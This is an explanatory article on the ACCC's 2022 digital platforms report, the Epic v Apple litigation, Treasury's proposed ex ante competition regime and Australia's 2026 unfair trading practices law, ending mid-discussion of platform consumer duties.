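# The ACCC's 2022 report on regulating digital platforms and its use for generative AI

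## What the report is and how the ACCC judged that existing law fell short

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) is the federal agency that enforces Australia's competition and consumer laws. In September 2022, it advised the government to write new rules for digital platforms, meaning the companies behind search engines, social media, private messaging, app stores, online marketplaces and advertising technology. It gave this advice in the fifth interim report (the 2022 report) of its *Digital platform services inquiry*, which studied these markets from 2020 to 2025. The ACCC later applied the same scheme to generative AI.

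*Explaining ACCC* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agency as an independent statutory authority in the Treasury portfolio. It administers the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. Part IV of the Act contains the main competition rules, including bans on agreements that substantially lessen competition (section 45), misuse of market power (section 46) and anti-competitive exclusive dealing (section 47). The Australian Consumer Law, in Schedule 2 of the Act, bans misleading and unconscionable conduct, among other things.

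These general rules apply across industries, and the competition rules work mostly after the event: the regulator or an injured party sues over a company's conduct, and a court decides whether it was illegal. An ex ante rule sets a company's duties in advance, so the regulator does not have to wait for harm and then prove it. In 2022 the ACCC had to decide whether platforms needed ex ante rules.

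### From the first inquiry to the government's response

The ACCC began examining digital platforms in 2017. Its first inquiry, on news and advertising, ended with a final report in July 2019. On 10 February 2020 the government directed it to run the five-year inquiry. The terms of reference required an interim report to the Treasurer every six months (Downes, Cameron and Hick 2023, *The ACCC's Ongoing Digital Platforms Services Inquiry*). Earlier interim reports each covered a particular kind of service, such as app stores or online marketplaces. For the fifth, the ACCC drew on all its work since 2017 and asked whether the law should change.

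It put that question to the public in a discussion paper on 28 February 2022. More than 90 submissions followed, from industry, consumer bodies, small business groups, academics and other regulators, and according to Downes and colleagues they held a wide range of views. The ACCC's *September 2022 interim report* (2022) page lists two roundtables held by videoconference, one on competition on 1 June and one on consumer protection on 7 June. The ACCC also consulted its counterparts in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Germany, Japan and Korea. It delivered the report on 30 September 2022 and published it on 11 November, with four recommendations:

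1. The government should introduce consumer measures for the whole economy, including a ban on unfair trading practices, which manipulate consumers to their detriment but may escape the older bans.
2. Digital platforms should carry extra consumer duties, covering scams, harmful apps, fake reviews and the handling of disputes.
3. Mandatory codes of conduct, each written for one type of service, should bind the platforms that the government designates.
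4. Those codes should address a list of harmful conduct, including self-preferencing (a platform favouring its own products over those of rivals that depend on it) and tying (supplying one product only on condition that the customer also takes another).

In *ACCC report into digital platform services*, the Treasurer and the Assistant Treasurer, Chalmers and Jones (2022), welcomed the report on the day it was published. The government responded a year later, on 8 December 2023, when it gave "in-principle support" to all the recommendations and, as the ACCC (2024) recorded, said it would consult on a legislative framework for the competition measures. Treasury published a proposal for the competition regime a year after that.

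### Why the ACCC thought litigation was not enough

The ACCC's enforcement commissioner explained the reasoning in a 2023 speech, *A complementary regulatory regime for digital platforms*. The commissioner, who had spent 24 years as a partner in commercial law firms, claimed to be a "competition purist" with faith in general rules and presented the case for special rules for digital platforms as a change of mind.

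The argument starts from the fact that many platform services become more useful as more people join and cost less per user to run as they grow. Users stay with what they already have, switching is a nuisance, and newcomers struggle to match the data an incumbent collects. Markets with all these features tend to become dominated by one or two firms. The commissioner's example was the software publishers use to place advertisements on their pages, where Google had 90 to 100 per cent of impressions in Australia.

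The ACCC was worried about companies that control a service their rivals need while also competing against them. A large market share is not unlawful in itself, but a company in this position can hinder its rivals and gains when it does. According to the ACCC's media release on the 2022 report, large platforms have "the ability and incentive" to engage in conduct that harms competition. In its 2017 Google Shopping decision, for example, the European Commission found that from 2008 Google had systematically given its own price-comparison service prominent placement in search results and demoted competing services. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion.

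That case also took more than seven years from the opening of the formal investigation, and the last part of the argument was that courts are too slow. The commissioner had once defended the company Cement Australia in competition proceedings that the ACCC pursued for ten years, and said that platform cases made those proceedings "look like a doddle". Delay can also make a remedy less effective in markets that tip towards one dominant firm, because rivals may have gone by the time a court rules and nobody can know what they would have built. The commissioner cited the European Union's choice screen, which asks phone users to pick a search engine, and suggested that it had done little for competition partly because it came so late.

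The ACCC must also bring evidence of specific past conduct and of its purpose or effect, and much of that evidence is with executives and engineers outside Australia. The case covers only what the ACCC has pleaded. The commissioner asked whether a business strategy pursued over many years could count as "conduct" under the Act, or whether the ACCC would have to plead each step separately. Because the court's orders are based on its findings about one practice, a platform that loses can use a different practice to achieve much the same result.

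On these grounds the ACCC concluded in 2022 that enforcement of existing laws, in Australia and overseas, had "proven insufficient" to deal with the conduct quickly or effectively. The ACCC had an interest in this conclusion because it would administer the new regime it was asking for. Australian courts have since decided cases that can be used to check its account.

### What a claimant must prove under section 46

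The ban on misuse of market power is the provision closest to the ACCC's concerns. A claimant must prove that a company has a substantial degree of power in a market, that it engaged in particular conduct, and that this conduct had the purpose, effect or likely effect of substantially lessening competition.

To establish market power, the claimant usually has to define the market first. Economists often ask whether a single seller of a set of products could profitably raise the price by a small but significant amount. If so, those products form a market. The commissioner pointed out that this test works poorly for free services. Economists can instead ask whether the seller could profitably lower quality, but then someone has to decide to what extent more advertising or less privacy counts as lower quality.

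To judge the effect of conduct, a court compares the likely future with the conduct to the likely future without it, as Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia described in *Anthony v Apple Inc* (2025). The future without the conduct has never happened, so each side hires experts to construct it.

Section 46 became easier to use in 2017, when claimants no longer had to show that a company had taken advantage of its market power. Maurice Blackburn, a law firm that acted for app users and developers in the Apple litigation, quotes Justice Beach's observation that the amended section does not expressly require a causal link between the power and the conduct. When the ACCC called existing law insufficient in 2022, no Australian court had yet decided a contested case under the new wording.

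### Epic Games against Apple and Google

A private company, Epic Games, brought the first such case. In August 2020 Epic added its own payment system to its video game Fortnite, which avoided the commission of about 30 per cent that Apple and Google charged on in-app purchases. Both companies removed Fortnite from their app stores. Epic sued Apple in the Federal Court in November 2020 and Google in March 2021.

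Apple first won a temporary stay of the proceedings. Epic appealed, and the ACCC appeared as a friend of the court to support the principle that Australian courts should hear important Australian competition cases. Justice Beach tried the case jointly with two class actions from March to July 2024 and gave judgment on 12 August 2025.

Epic won on section 46. *Epic wins cases against Apple and Google in Australia* (Gilbert + Tobin, 2025) summarises the findings. Apple was essentially a monopolist both in distributing apps for its phones and tablets and in processing payments inside those apps, and it had misused its power in both markets. Its conduct in app distribution was anti-competitive in both purpose and effect. Apple argued that its restrictions protected users' security. The judge accepted that Apple had a security rationale but held that its anti-competitive purpose was still substantial.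 He also noted that Apple already allowed other payment methods for physical goods without security problems. Google had misused its power in the two equivalent markets on Android devices. It also had substantial power in a third market, the licensing of mobile operating systems to phone makers, but had not misused it. Epic's other claims, under sections 45 and 47 and for unconscionable conduct, failed against both companies.

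The remedy took another fourteen months. Google left the dispute through a worldwide settlement that cut its standard commission to at most 20 per cent, and the court dismissed Epic's claim against it by consent in March 2026. The court heard argument on relief against Apple, with written submissions from the ACCC on the public interest, and made its orders on 22 October 2026. *Apple ordered to allow third-party app stores in Australia* (Information Age, 2026) reported that Apple must let Australian users install apps from other stores and directly from the web, and must let developers point customers to other ways of paying. Apple may not charge fees on purchases made in those other stores. Apps from outside its own store must still pass an automated security or privacy scan. *Australian Court Orders Apple to Readmit Fortnite After Competition Ruling* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the starting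 date as 1 March 2027, though Apple may ask the court to move it to 3 May. Apple has said it will appeal and seek a stay in the meantime.

The ACCC was right about how long cases take under existing law. Epic waited four years and nine months for a finding and almost six years for orders. If those orders survive, they will take effect more than nine years after the conduct began in 2017. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties of this kind in advance, and Apple had to admit other app stores there in 2024. But advance rules do not settle everything. Gilbert + Tobin noted in 2025 that European regulators were still scrutinising how Apple and Google had complied and what fees they charged.

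The ACCC's fears about proof and remedies look overstated by comparison. Justice Beach accepted Epic's market definitions. In the class actions, he found that commissions would probably have been materially lower without the unlawful conduct, although he could not yet say by how much. The commissioner had also expected courts to go no further than narrow orders against repeating the proven conduct. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Epic Games Inc v Apple Inc (No 2)* (2026), the parties disputed how far the court's power to grant injunctions went. The resulting orders include a scanning requirement and a ban on certain fees, and they read much like a code of conduct for one company.

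### The Google pre-installation case

The ACCC's own case was shorter and ended by agreement. Between December 2019 and March 2021, Google had understandings with Telstra and Optus, Australia's two largest telecoms companies, that they would install Google Search and no competing search engine on the Android phones they sold, in return for a share of Google's advertising revenue. The ACCC took up the matter after its inquiry examined search defaults, and filed proceedings on 18 August 2025. According to the ACCC's *Google admits anti-competitive conduct involving Google Search in Australia* (2025), Google admitted two breaches of section 45 and agreed to propose a penalty of A$55 million. Justice Mark Moshinsky later approved that sum, as AAP reported in *Search hit court orders massive fine against Google*.

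Because the breach was of section 45, the ACCC did not have to prove substantial market power. Besides the fine, it obtained a court-enforceable undertaking from Google to remove certain pre-installation and default restrictions from Google's contracts with phone makers and telecoms companies. Telstra, Optus and a third company, TPG, had given their own undertakings in 2024. These promises reach well beyond the sixteen months of admitted conduct, which the ACCC had said is hard to achieve through litigation. But they depended on Google's willingness to settle. They also came late, as the ACCC filed its case more than four years after the admitted conduct ended. A Google spokesperson told Capital Brief, in *Google agrees to $55m fine over anti-competitive deals with Telstra, Optus*, that the provisions had not been in its agreements "for some time".

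### Should enforcement come first?

Critics of the ACCC's approach think regulators should use existing law before asking for more. This principle goes back to the 1993 Hilmer report, which shaped Australia's modern competition law and held that competition rules should apply uniformly across the economy. General rules can still apply as an industry changes. A court also examines what a practice did and hears the company's reasons for it, which is how Justice Beach upheld some of Epic's claims and rejected others. Rules written in advance lose some of that precision. For instance, Downes and colleagues report that the ACCC wanted the codes to be able to cover clauses that stop sellers from charging less on other platforms, although it acknowledged that it had not found such clauses in widespread use.

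The Epic judgment strengthened this side of the debate. Gilbert + Tobin took it to suggest that enforcement after the event "can still be effective", at a time when Australian efforts to legislate had stalled. It is also unclear how hard the regulator had tried to enforce existing law. Chambers and Partners (2025), in *Antitrust Litigation 2025*, counted 18 section 46 cases since late 2017, all but two involving private litigants. New legislation has also been slow. When the ACCC (2026) announced its intervention in the Apple case, three and a half years after the 2022 report, the government had committed to introducing a regime but had not yet done so. The court made its orders against Apple that October.

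The ACCC says Australia does not have to choose between new regulation and enforcing existing law. The commissioner called the proposed regime a complement to enforcement, and the ACCC has kept bringing cases while it waits for the new rules. The commissioner also said that leaving the big cases to American and European agencies would do nothing for the Australian consumers and small businesses who lose out in the meantime. Few of those businesses could pay for years of litigation before getting a ruling, as Epic, a multi-billion dollar company, did.

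Both Australian cases also had facts that were comparatively favourable to the claimant. The restrictions were in written contracts or in the visible design of a phone, and Epic's case involved a commission that could be measured. It would be much harder to bring a case against a free search engine for ranking a competitor lower with an algorithm kept overseas. The ACCC's argument for setting rules in advance is still strong for that sort of conduct.

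## How to designate a platform and write its code of conduct

The third and fourth recommendations of the 2022 report set out how to make rules in advance. Parliament would pass a law containing general principles. A regulator would then write a code of conduct for one type of service, such as app stores. Either the regulator or a minister would name the companies that had to follow the code, and the regulator would monitor them and act against breaches.

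*Small steps before a giant leap*, by the law firm Corrs, lists the ACCC's three principles: platforms should compete on the merits, consumers should be able to make informed choices that count, and platforms should treat their users fairly and openly. These principles are too broad for an engineer to use in deciding how to rank apps, so the codes would contain the detail. Each designation would cover a company's role in one service, so a company could have duties as the owner of an app store but none as the owner of a messaging service.

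The Platform Law Blog's *Why it is now clear that the Australian ex ante regime will ...* (2022) quotes the ACCC's explanation that designation would come alongside the code or after it, and would create no new duties until the code took effect. Even a designated company could therefore carry on as before if the code were delayed.

### Which companies to designate

The ACCC suggested combining several criteria for designating platforms, which the law firm Allens summarises in *Mandatory sector-specific codes for 'designated' digital platforms with targeted obligations*. They include the number of monthly active users in Australia, Australian or global revenue, substantial market power, and whether the company operates several platform services. The last criterion matters because a company with several services can use one to favour another.

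Numerical tests are quick and leave little to dispute, and a company can tell from its own records whether it is likely to qualify. But size is a rough guide to market power. A messaging app may have millions of users who also have two other messaging apps on their phones. A tool for selling advertising space may be unavoidable for publishers even though no consumers use it. Revenue can mislead too, because global companies may book money earned from Australian users through overseas subsidiaries.

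A judgement-based test lets the regulator consider whether businesses have any other way to reach their customers, but it brings back some of the arguments about market power that make court cases slow. It works best after a numerical test has ruled out most companies.

### What a code may cover

The fourth recommendation names nine kinds of conduct. The duties in the table are among the options that Allens reports from the ACCC.

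| Conduct | Example | What a code could require |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preferencing | An app store lists its owner's music app above better-matched rivals | Rank the owner's apps without favour |
| Tying | An app store accepts only apps that use its own payment system | Let developers choose another payment system |
| Exclusive pre-installation and default agreements | A search company pays a phone maker to install no other search engine | End the exclusivity, or show users a choice of search engines |
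| Obstacles to switching | A phone's menus make it confusing to change the default browser | Remove designs that steer users away from switching |
| Obstacles to interoperability | A phone gives its maker's payment app access to a chip that rival apps cannot use | Give rivals reasonable access to the same hardware and software |
| Data-related barriers | A search engine alone holds the records of searches and clicks that rivals need to improve their results | Share some of those records, with privacy safeguards |
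| Lack of transparency | An advertising service does not show publishers what fees it takes | Publish average fees |
| Unfair dealings with business users | An app store makes its terms much worse and gives developers no way to object | Address significant and unwarranted changes |
| Exclusivity and price parity clauses | A marketplace forbids sellers from charging less elsewhere | Leave sellers free to choose their channels and prices |

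A narrowly worded duty would be easy to evade. For example, an app store could allow other payment systems but treat developers who use them worse. The ACCC said that a ban on tying may also have to cover such retaliation.

### How the European and British designs differ

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets a single list of duties for every company designated as a "gatekeeper". The European Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it passes thresholds that include annual European turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion. Its service must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. By December 2024 the Commission had designated seven companies for 24 services. The duties apply six months after designation, without the need to wait for a code, but the same list has to suit search engines, social networks and app stores.

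Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows the regulator to set duties firm by firm. A firm must have global turnover above £25 billion or British turnover above £1 billion. The regulator must also find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. Duties set this way can fit the firm's business closely, but the regulator has to repeat the work for each firm, and two competitors may end up with different rules.

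The ACCC's design falls between the two. All designated app stores would follow the same code, which would not have to suit search engines. The Platform Law Blog considered this closer to the British model, which it preferred for its flexibility. However, according to Corrs, the ACCC accepted that writing several codes could slow the scheme down and require more resources.

### What Treasury kept and changed

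The Australian Treasury's *A new digital competition regime* (December 2024) set out the government's own version. Treasury kept the designation of a company for a particular service and the detailed rules for each type of service. It added broad duties in the Act itself, which would bind every designated company in running its designated service, even before rules for that type of service existed. This would close the gap that the 2022 design left between designating a company and having a code in place.

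The broad duties would target anti-competitive self-preferencing, anti-competitive tying, obstacles to switching, restrictions on interoperability, unfair treatment of business users and lack of transparency. The word "anti-competitive" may let a company argue that its conduct did not harm competition, and arguments of that kind prolong cases under section 46. Treasury proposes to address this by automatically treating a breach of a service-level rule as a breach of the related broad duty. Much of the enforcement would therefore still rely on the service-level rules.

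Three of the ACCC's nine categories have no broad duty of their own in this list: exclusive pre-installation and default agreements, data-related barriers, and exclusivity and price parity clauses. Treasury offered the six duties only as examples, so the other categories could still be added. Leaving out exclusive pre-installation is still odd, since Google later admitted to such a deal in the ACCC's search case.

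Treasury's proposal would also give elected politicians more of the decisions. The ACCC would investigate a category of service, normally within six months, and the minister would decide whom to designate. A designation would last five years and could be renewed. The government would write the service-level rules in consultation with the ACCC, whereas in 2022 the ACCC wanted the regulator to make the codes. The ACCC might still get a limited power to settle technical details.

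Treasury proposed starting with app stores and advertising technology, and asked whether to include social media. It left search out of this first group, although search rankings are harder to challenge in court than the app store terms at issue in the Epic litigation.

Companies could also reuse the measures they had introduced to comply with similar laws overseas. A company would offer to introduce the same measures in Australia, and the ACCC could accept the offer or negotiate changes. Once the ACCC accepted it, the law would treat the company as meeting the Australian duties that the offer covered. This would save both sides work, but the approach depends on the overseas measures being good. If European regulators were still disputing whether a company's changes were adequate, the ACCC would have to decide for itself.

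### An app store that ranks its own apps first

Suppose a company makes phones and runs the only app store on them. It also makes a budgeting app. When people search the store for "budget", this app appears first, above three rivals with better ratings and more downloads.

The first step would be designation. Treasury proposed scaling overseas thresholds to Australia's size but gave no figures. The EU's threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of its population, and a tenth of Australia's would be roughly 2.8 million people. If the store has 10 million Australian users, it would be well above that. The ACCC would then consider the store's market position and whether developers have another way to reach people with these phones. Since they do not, the ACCC would advise designation and the minister would designate the company for its app store.

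The service-level rules forbid a designated app store from favouring its own apps in search rankings. To prove a breach, the ACCC would have to show that the store did this. If the rule is drafted plainly enough, the ACCC would not also have to define a market or work out how competition would have developed without the conduct.

The company might reply that its app ranks first for privacy reasons, because it keeps financial records on the phone while rivals upload them. The store can reasonably consider this when ranking apps, provided it gives the same credit to any other app that keeps records on the phone. The company would then not be favouring itself and would need no special permission.

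If the app store still wanted to favour its own budgeting app, it would have to apply to the ACCC for an exemption and obey the rule in the meantime. Treasury suggested a high threshold for exemptions and described the British test as one model. Under that test, the benefits to users must outweigh the harm to competition and must be impossible to achieve without the conduct. The conduct must also be proportionate and must not eliminate effective competition. Favouring the budgeting app would fail this test because the store could protect privacy just as well by scoring every app on privacy.

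Checking compliance would require data from inside the company. Treasury considered annual compliance reports and rules requiring companies to keep records in a standard format, and proposed that the ACCC could use its existing powers to compel documents and testimony. With that access, the ACCC could have the company run 1,000 common searches twice, once normally and once without any information about who made each app. If the company's own apps came first in 400 searches on the first run and 250 on the second, ownership would be affecting the results.

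This test would miss subtler favouritism, such as the store ranking preinstalled apps higher, which might in practice mean only its own. The ACCC would therefore also need a list of the ranking factors, with the weight of each and the reason for it. Somebody would still have to judge whether those reasons were good, but that dispute would be much narrower than one about competition in a whole market.

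### The maximum penalty

Treasury considered the existing maximum penalties in the Competition and Consumer Act suitable. It described the maximum as the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit from the breach, or 30 per cent of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach. Under the Act, however, the turnover figure applies only if the court cannot work out the benefit. Adjusted turnover broadly means sales connected with Australia.

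Say the budgeting app held its unfair position for two years, and the company's adjusted turnover was A$3 billion a year. If the court found the company gained A$40 million, the maximum would be A$120 million. If the court could not put a value on the gain, the maximum would be 30 per cent of A$6 billion, or A$1.8 billion. Doubling the fixed sum to A$100 million would change neither result. It would matter for smaller gains, such as A$10 million, where the maximum would rise from A$50 million to A$100 million.

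The EU can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches. For a company with worldwide sales of A$400 billion, the lower rate allows a fine of up to A$40 billion. Australia's 30 per cent is a higher rate but applies to a far smaller sum. Treasury did not propose letting Australian courts break up a company, but it considered letting the ACCC require a platform to repeat in Australia a break-up it had carried out under a similar law overseas.

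### Objections to the scheme

Apple's security argument from the Epic case also applies to codes that would make phones accept other companies' stores and software. The ACCC's proposal made some allowance for this by letting platforms protect the safety and integrity of their software and hardware, according to *ACCC interim report calls for pro competition measures to end bad behavior*, a page by the Coalition for App Fairness, which campaigns against app store restrictions. This allowance answers Apple's argument well for app rankings and payment systems, where a company can usually apply the same security standard to everyone.

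This answer is weaker for shared search data, because search records can reveal a great deal about people. The ACCC recognised this problem and advised against putting data-access duties in any code until the government had finished reforming privacy law.

A second worry is that the rules will discourage innovation. Corrs warned that badly designed codes could deter investment or distort competition among platforms. *Australia's Digital Market Regulation*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes Australia's task as securing fair competition while "maintaining vital innovation partnerships". Supporters reply that dominant platforms can themselves hold back innovation. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 7*, by a committee that heard from Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, calls preventing abuse of market power essential to an innovative digital sector.

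The evidence for the benefits is thin so far. Treasury cited estimates that consumers would gain €13 billion a year from the European rules and £798 million a year from the British ones. Both estimates came from the governments promoting those rules, and neither measures the rules' actual effects. Treasury also accepted that regulation could make some services worse, more expensive or unavailable, and proposed exemptions partly for that reason.

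Lawyers also objected that companies could not know what they would have to do. Conventus Law's *The Australian competition watchdog's proposals suggest a more muscular approach* said the regulator would have wide discretion over which services to cover and what duties to impose, and would decide both only later. Corrs added that the codes would be partly insulated from legislative approval and judicial review. Treasury's version addresses many of these objections by putting the broad duties in the Act and leaving designation to a minister, though a minister may be easier to lobby than an independent regulator. Treasury also left open whether companies could appeal against the merits of decisions, as opposed to their legality.

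### Where the legislation stands

The regime is still a proposal. In August 2025 the ACCC's *Regulatory reform opportunities* (2025) listed it among the reforms that needed legislation. In spring 2026 the ACCC's Morag Bond told a conference that it had significant government support but "hasn't been implemented into legislation yet" (Sinha, *Australia's digital platforms regime yet to be legislated, regulator says*, 2026). Australia's submission to the OECD that June, *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), mentioned only an announced intention and Treasury's paper. No news of a bill had followed by early December 2026, so there are no designated companies or codes.

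Part of the delay comes from the number of consultations. After the ACCC's own consultation, Treasury held another from December 2022 to February 2023, and a third, on its own proposal, that closed on 14 February 2025. In 2022 The Platform Law Blog called the timetable "incredibly long" and expected the first binding duties in 2027 or 2028 if things went well. They now seem unlikely to start any earlier, since the ACCC would need up to six months for each designation investigation after Parliament passed the law.

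The United States has also put pressure on Australia. According to the American advocacy group Public Citizen, the US Trade Representative's 2026 report on foreign trade barriers lists digital competition laws from nine jurisdictions, including Australia's proposed rules. The CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the report's attention to "asymmetric platform regulation", meaning rules that apply only to some companies.

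This pressure may have slowed the government, but the public record does not establish that it did. The pressure did not stop Australia from passing other laws that affect the same companies. In August 2026 Parliament approved a 2.75 per cent levy on major platforms to support news, while an American lobby group was urging the Trade Representative to investigate it. The Assistant Treasurer said the levy "would stack up" against such an investigation (Maguire, 2026, *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe*). In November Parliament passed an online safety law that requires service providers to take measures to keep users safe (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The government may still have been reluctant to add a third dispute to these two.

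## How to protect users from unfair practices, scams and unresolved disputes

The ACCC's first two recommendations, which protect users, would apply much more widely than the codes of conduct, which would bind only designated companies. The ban on unfair trading practices covers businesses across the economy, and the extra consumer duties would apply to platforms of every size. Parliament passed a law against scams in 2025 and the ban on unfair trading in July 2026. Most of the other platform duties are still not law, and users have no general ombuds scheme for disputes with platforms.

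### Why the older bans miss some unfair conduct

Suppose a streaming service costs A$20 a month. Customers can join online in 30 seconds, but cancelling takes half a day because the cancellation page is deep in a menu and gives only a phone number with a long queue. Three parts of the Australian Consumer Law might apply, and Treasury's *Unfair trading practices protections for small businesses* (2026) explains the test for each.

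Section 18 bans misleading or deceptive conduct. A court considers whether the conduct would be likely to mislead a reasonable person, whatever the company intended. A service that falsely advertised easy online cancellation would probably breach it. In December 2025, the ACCC sued the meal-kit companies HelloFresh and Youfoodz, alleging that they misled customers into thinking they could easily cancel online. But this streaming service told customers the price and said that they could cancel by phone. Its failure to mention the queue is misleading only if customers could reasonably expect a warning, which would be hard to prove.

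Sections 20 and 21 ban unconscionable conduct. Section 20 protects people with a special disadvantage, such as illness or illiteracy, from anyone who exploits it. Section 21 is broader and lets a court consider whether conduct falls outside the norms of acceptable commercial behaviour, but the threshold is high. An ordinary customer waiting on hold has no special disadvantage, and the service could point to competitors that also keep customers waiting.

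The law on unfair contract terms covers standard form contracts. A term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, is not reasonably necessary to protect the company's legitimate interests, and would cause detriment. The streaming service's contract lets customers leave whenever they like, which is a fair term. The problem is the menu and the call centre, which are not terms of the contract.

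The ACCC's 2022 report listed other conduct that was unlikely to break these laws, including confusing designs that stop people changing their default search engine, and long privacy policies that bundle many consents. The ACCC first recommended a ban on unfair trading practices in 2019.

Recommendation 1 also called for stronger law on unfair contract terms. Since 9 November 2023, courts have been able to penalise companies that use such terms, and the law has covered more small business contracts. These changes owe little to the 2022 report, because the amending Act dates from the month the ACCC published the report. The government began reviewing the changes in February 2026.

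### What the new law bans

Parliament passed the Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Act on 2 July 2026, and its rules apply from 1 July 2027. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) sets out the general ban in section 28B. A business breaks it if its conduct in supplying or offering goods or services to a consumer has both of these features:

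- The conduct manipulates the consumer, or unreasonably distorts the environment in which the consumer makes a decision, or is likely to do so.
- It causes the consumer detriment, financial or otherwise, or is likely to.

The streaming service would probably break this ban. The explanatory memorandum, which sets out what the government intends the bill to do, describes distortion as including obstructing a consumer who has already made a decision, such as to seek a refund. Detriment can include wasted time and frustration, so a customer who loses half a day suffers detriment even if they cancel before the next A$20 payment. Because likely detriment is enough, the ACCC could challenge the design without first finding a customer who had lost anything.

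The section lists conduct that may be unfair, depending on the circumstances, such as getting in the way of consumers' legal rights, leaving out material information or presenting it in an overwhelming way, and designing a website that puts consumers under unreasonable pressure. Lawyers often call such designs, including false countdown timers, "dark patterns".

### Added charges and subscriptions

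The Act also has specific rules for two common practices. The first is drip pricing, where a seller adds unavoidable fees as the customer moves towards payment. Suppose an online shop sells shoes for A$60 and charges A$9 per order for delivery. Wherever it displays the A$60, it must show the A$9 prominently nearby and state that the fee applies once per transaction and whether the A$60 includes it. If the shop cannot calculate the fee yet, it must show how it will calculate it. Optional extras and payment surcharges are exempt.

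The subscription rules cover contracts that keep charging people until they cancel, including free trials that turn into paid plans. Thompson, Hick and colleagues describe the main duties in *Australia's new unfair trading practices regime*. Before a customer signs up, the supplier must clearly disclose the payments, the length of the contract, how it renews and how to end it. The way to cancel must be easy to find and straightforward, with only the steps reasonably necessary to end the contract and protect the subscriber. A company that lets people join online must also let them cancel online. The streaming service's phone queue would break this rule, and the ACCC would not have to prove manipulation or detriment.

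The requirements for reminders are less certain. In November 2025 the government said businesses would have to notify customers before a free trial ended. The Act leaves such notices to regulations, and the government had not indicated what it would require when Thompson and colleagues wrote, after the law had passed.

Existing customers will benefit too. According to Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026), the subscription rules will apply to older contracts that renew, continue or change after the start date. The general ban will apply to any conduct from that date, even if the customer signed up earlier.

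### Whether small businesses are covered

The ACCC wanted protection for small businesses as well as consumers, but the Act only partly provides it. The general ban protects only individual consumers. The subscription rules also protect a business on a standard form contract if it has fewer than 100 employees or an annual turnover below A$10 million. Lawyers disagree about whether the drip pricing rule protects small businesses. Mallesons thinks they can benefit when they buy ordinary household goods or services, while Thompson and colleagues say the rule does not apply to offers made to businesses.

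A self-employed designer who pays for photo software could therefore use the new cancellation rule, but could not rely on the general ban if the software company manipulated her into an expensive plan. In June 2026, Treasury proposed extending the ban to protect small businesses that buy as consumers do, which would generally include purchases of up to A$100,000. It also asked whether to regulate unfair dealings between businesses more widely. Submissions closed on 10 July. The new law does not currently cover financial services, but the government is considering similar protections there.

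### How strong the evidence of need is

In the final report on its inquiry, dated March 2025, the ACCC reported that 72 per cent of survey respondents who had bought something on a general online marketplace in the previous year had encountered at least one potentially unfair practice. The figure comes from Lonergan Research's *ACCC DPSI Consumer Survey Research Report* (2025), which the ACCC commissioned. Lonergan surveyed more than 3,000 Australians aged 14 and over in October and November 2024.

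That number includes both nuisances and real losses. The most common complaint, at 42 per cent, was marketing email about items the shopper had looked at or left in the cart. Fewer had discovered undisclosed fees at the checkout (21 per cent), clicked on a search result without realising it was an advertisement (20 per cent), or accidentally signed up for a paid subscription because of the wording (10 per cent).

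A survey like this can show how many people remember an experience, but not whether a company broke the law, how much money people lost, or whether existing law already covers the conduct. The 72 per cent figure is weak evidence for a new ban because it includes people who received only a single reminder email. The 10 per cent who subscribed by accident are better evidence, since that mistake costs money.

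The Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC), which campaigns for stronger consumer law, estimated in August 2024 that 75 per cent of Australians with subscriptions had had a negative experience when trying to cancel one, and that 10 per cent had given up and kept paying. It also found that large platforms had not changed their cancellation processes worldwide in response to the European Union's Digital Services Act. Australians therefore could not count on benefiting from European rules without a law of their own.

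### Objections to the ban's breadth

Business groups doubted that Australia needed the ban. The Law Council of Australia's competition and consumer committee argued that the ACCC already wins cases over hidden fees and subscription traps, and that guidance would deal with any remaining uncertainty. The committee has a point about fees, since Dendy Cinemas agreed in June 2025 to pay a penalty after the ACCC alleged that it had shown an unavoidable booking fee only at the last stage of checkout. The argument is weaker for cancellation, because the ACCC's cases there depend on a false impression. The ACCC has little basis for a case under section 18 against a company that openly tells customers they must phone to cancel.

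The Australian Industry Group, which represents employers, worried more about vagueness. It said a court might later decide that an ordinary message urging customers to hurry was manipulation. It also said "wasted time" was too loose a measure of harm, and wanted the ban to cover only practices that cause material financial detriment.

The government answered in the explanatory memorandum that manipulation means wrongful interference that changes a consumer's behaviour against their interests. It did not intend to cover "legitimate, reasonable or generally accepted" sales practices. It also described detriment as an established legal principle, and courts have considered distress and embarrassment in unconscionable conduct cases.

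This should reassure a shop advertising a genuine weekend sale. It does not settle harder cases, because section 28B itself contains no exception for accepted practices, and many dark patterns are so common that companies could call them accepted. The draft banned only "unreasonable" manipulation, but the government removed that word after consultation, moving away from what business wanted. Limiting the ban to financial loss would have excused the streaming service whenever a customer managed to cancel in time, however many hours it took.

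The Law Council's committee also opposed fines for breaches of the general ban, but the government kept them. The maximum fine for companies is the Act's usual one, in which the fixed sum is now A$100 million. The government gave businesses a year to prepare and, according to Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026), paid the ACCC to produce guidance.

Consumer groups, including the CPRC, thought the draft was too narrow. They wanted a plain statement that businesses must not act unfairly, and complained that the draft concentrated on the sale and neglected problems that arise afterwards. The Act does not expressly ban setting prices based on a shopper's browsing history or forcing people to create an account for a single purchase, though either might break the general ban in some circumstances. Britain's 2024 Act lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely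 claiming that an offer is about to end. The Australian Act lists only conduct that may be unfair, so businesses and consumers will have to wait for court decisions to know where the limits are. In *Countdown is on until unfair is illegal* (2026), the CPRC nevertheless welcomed the law as a major step forward.

### The duties the ACCC wanted for platforms

The ACCC also wanted duties for platforms that carry scams, harmful apps and fake reviews, because a ban on unfair trading does little to stop scammers, who are already breaking the law and may be impossible to find. It found that platforms had sometimes failed to remove such material even after someone reported it.

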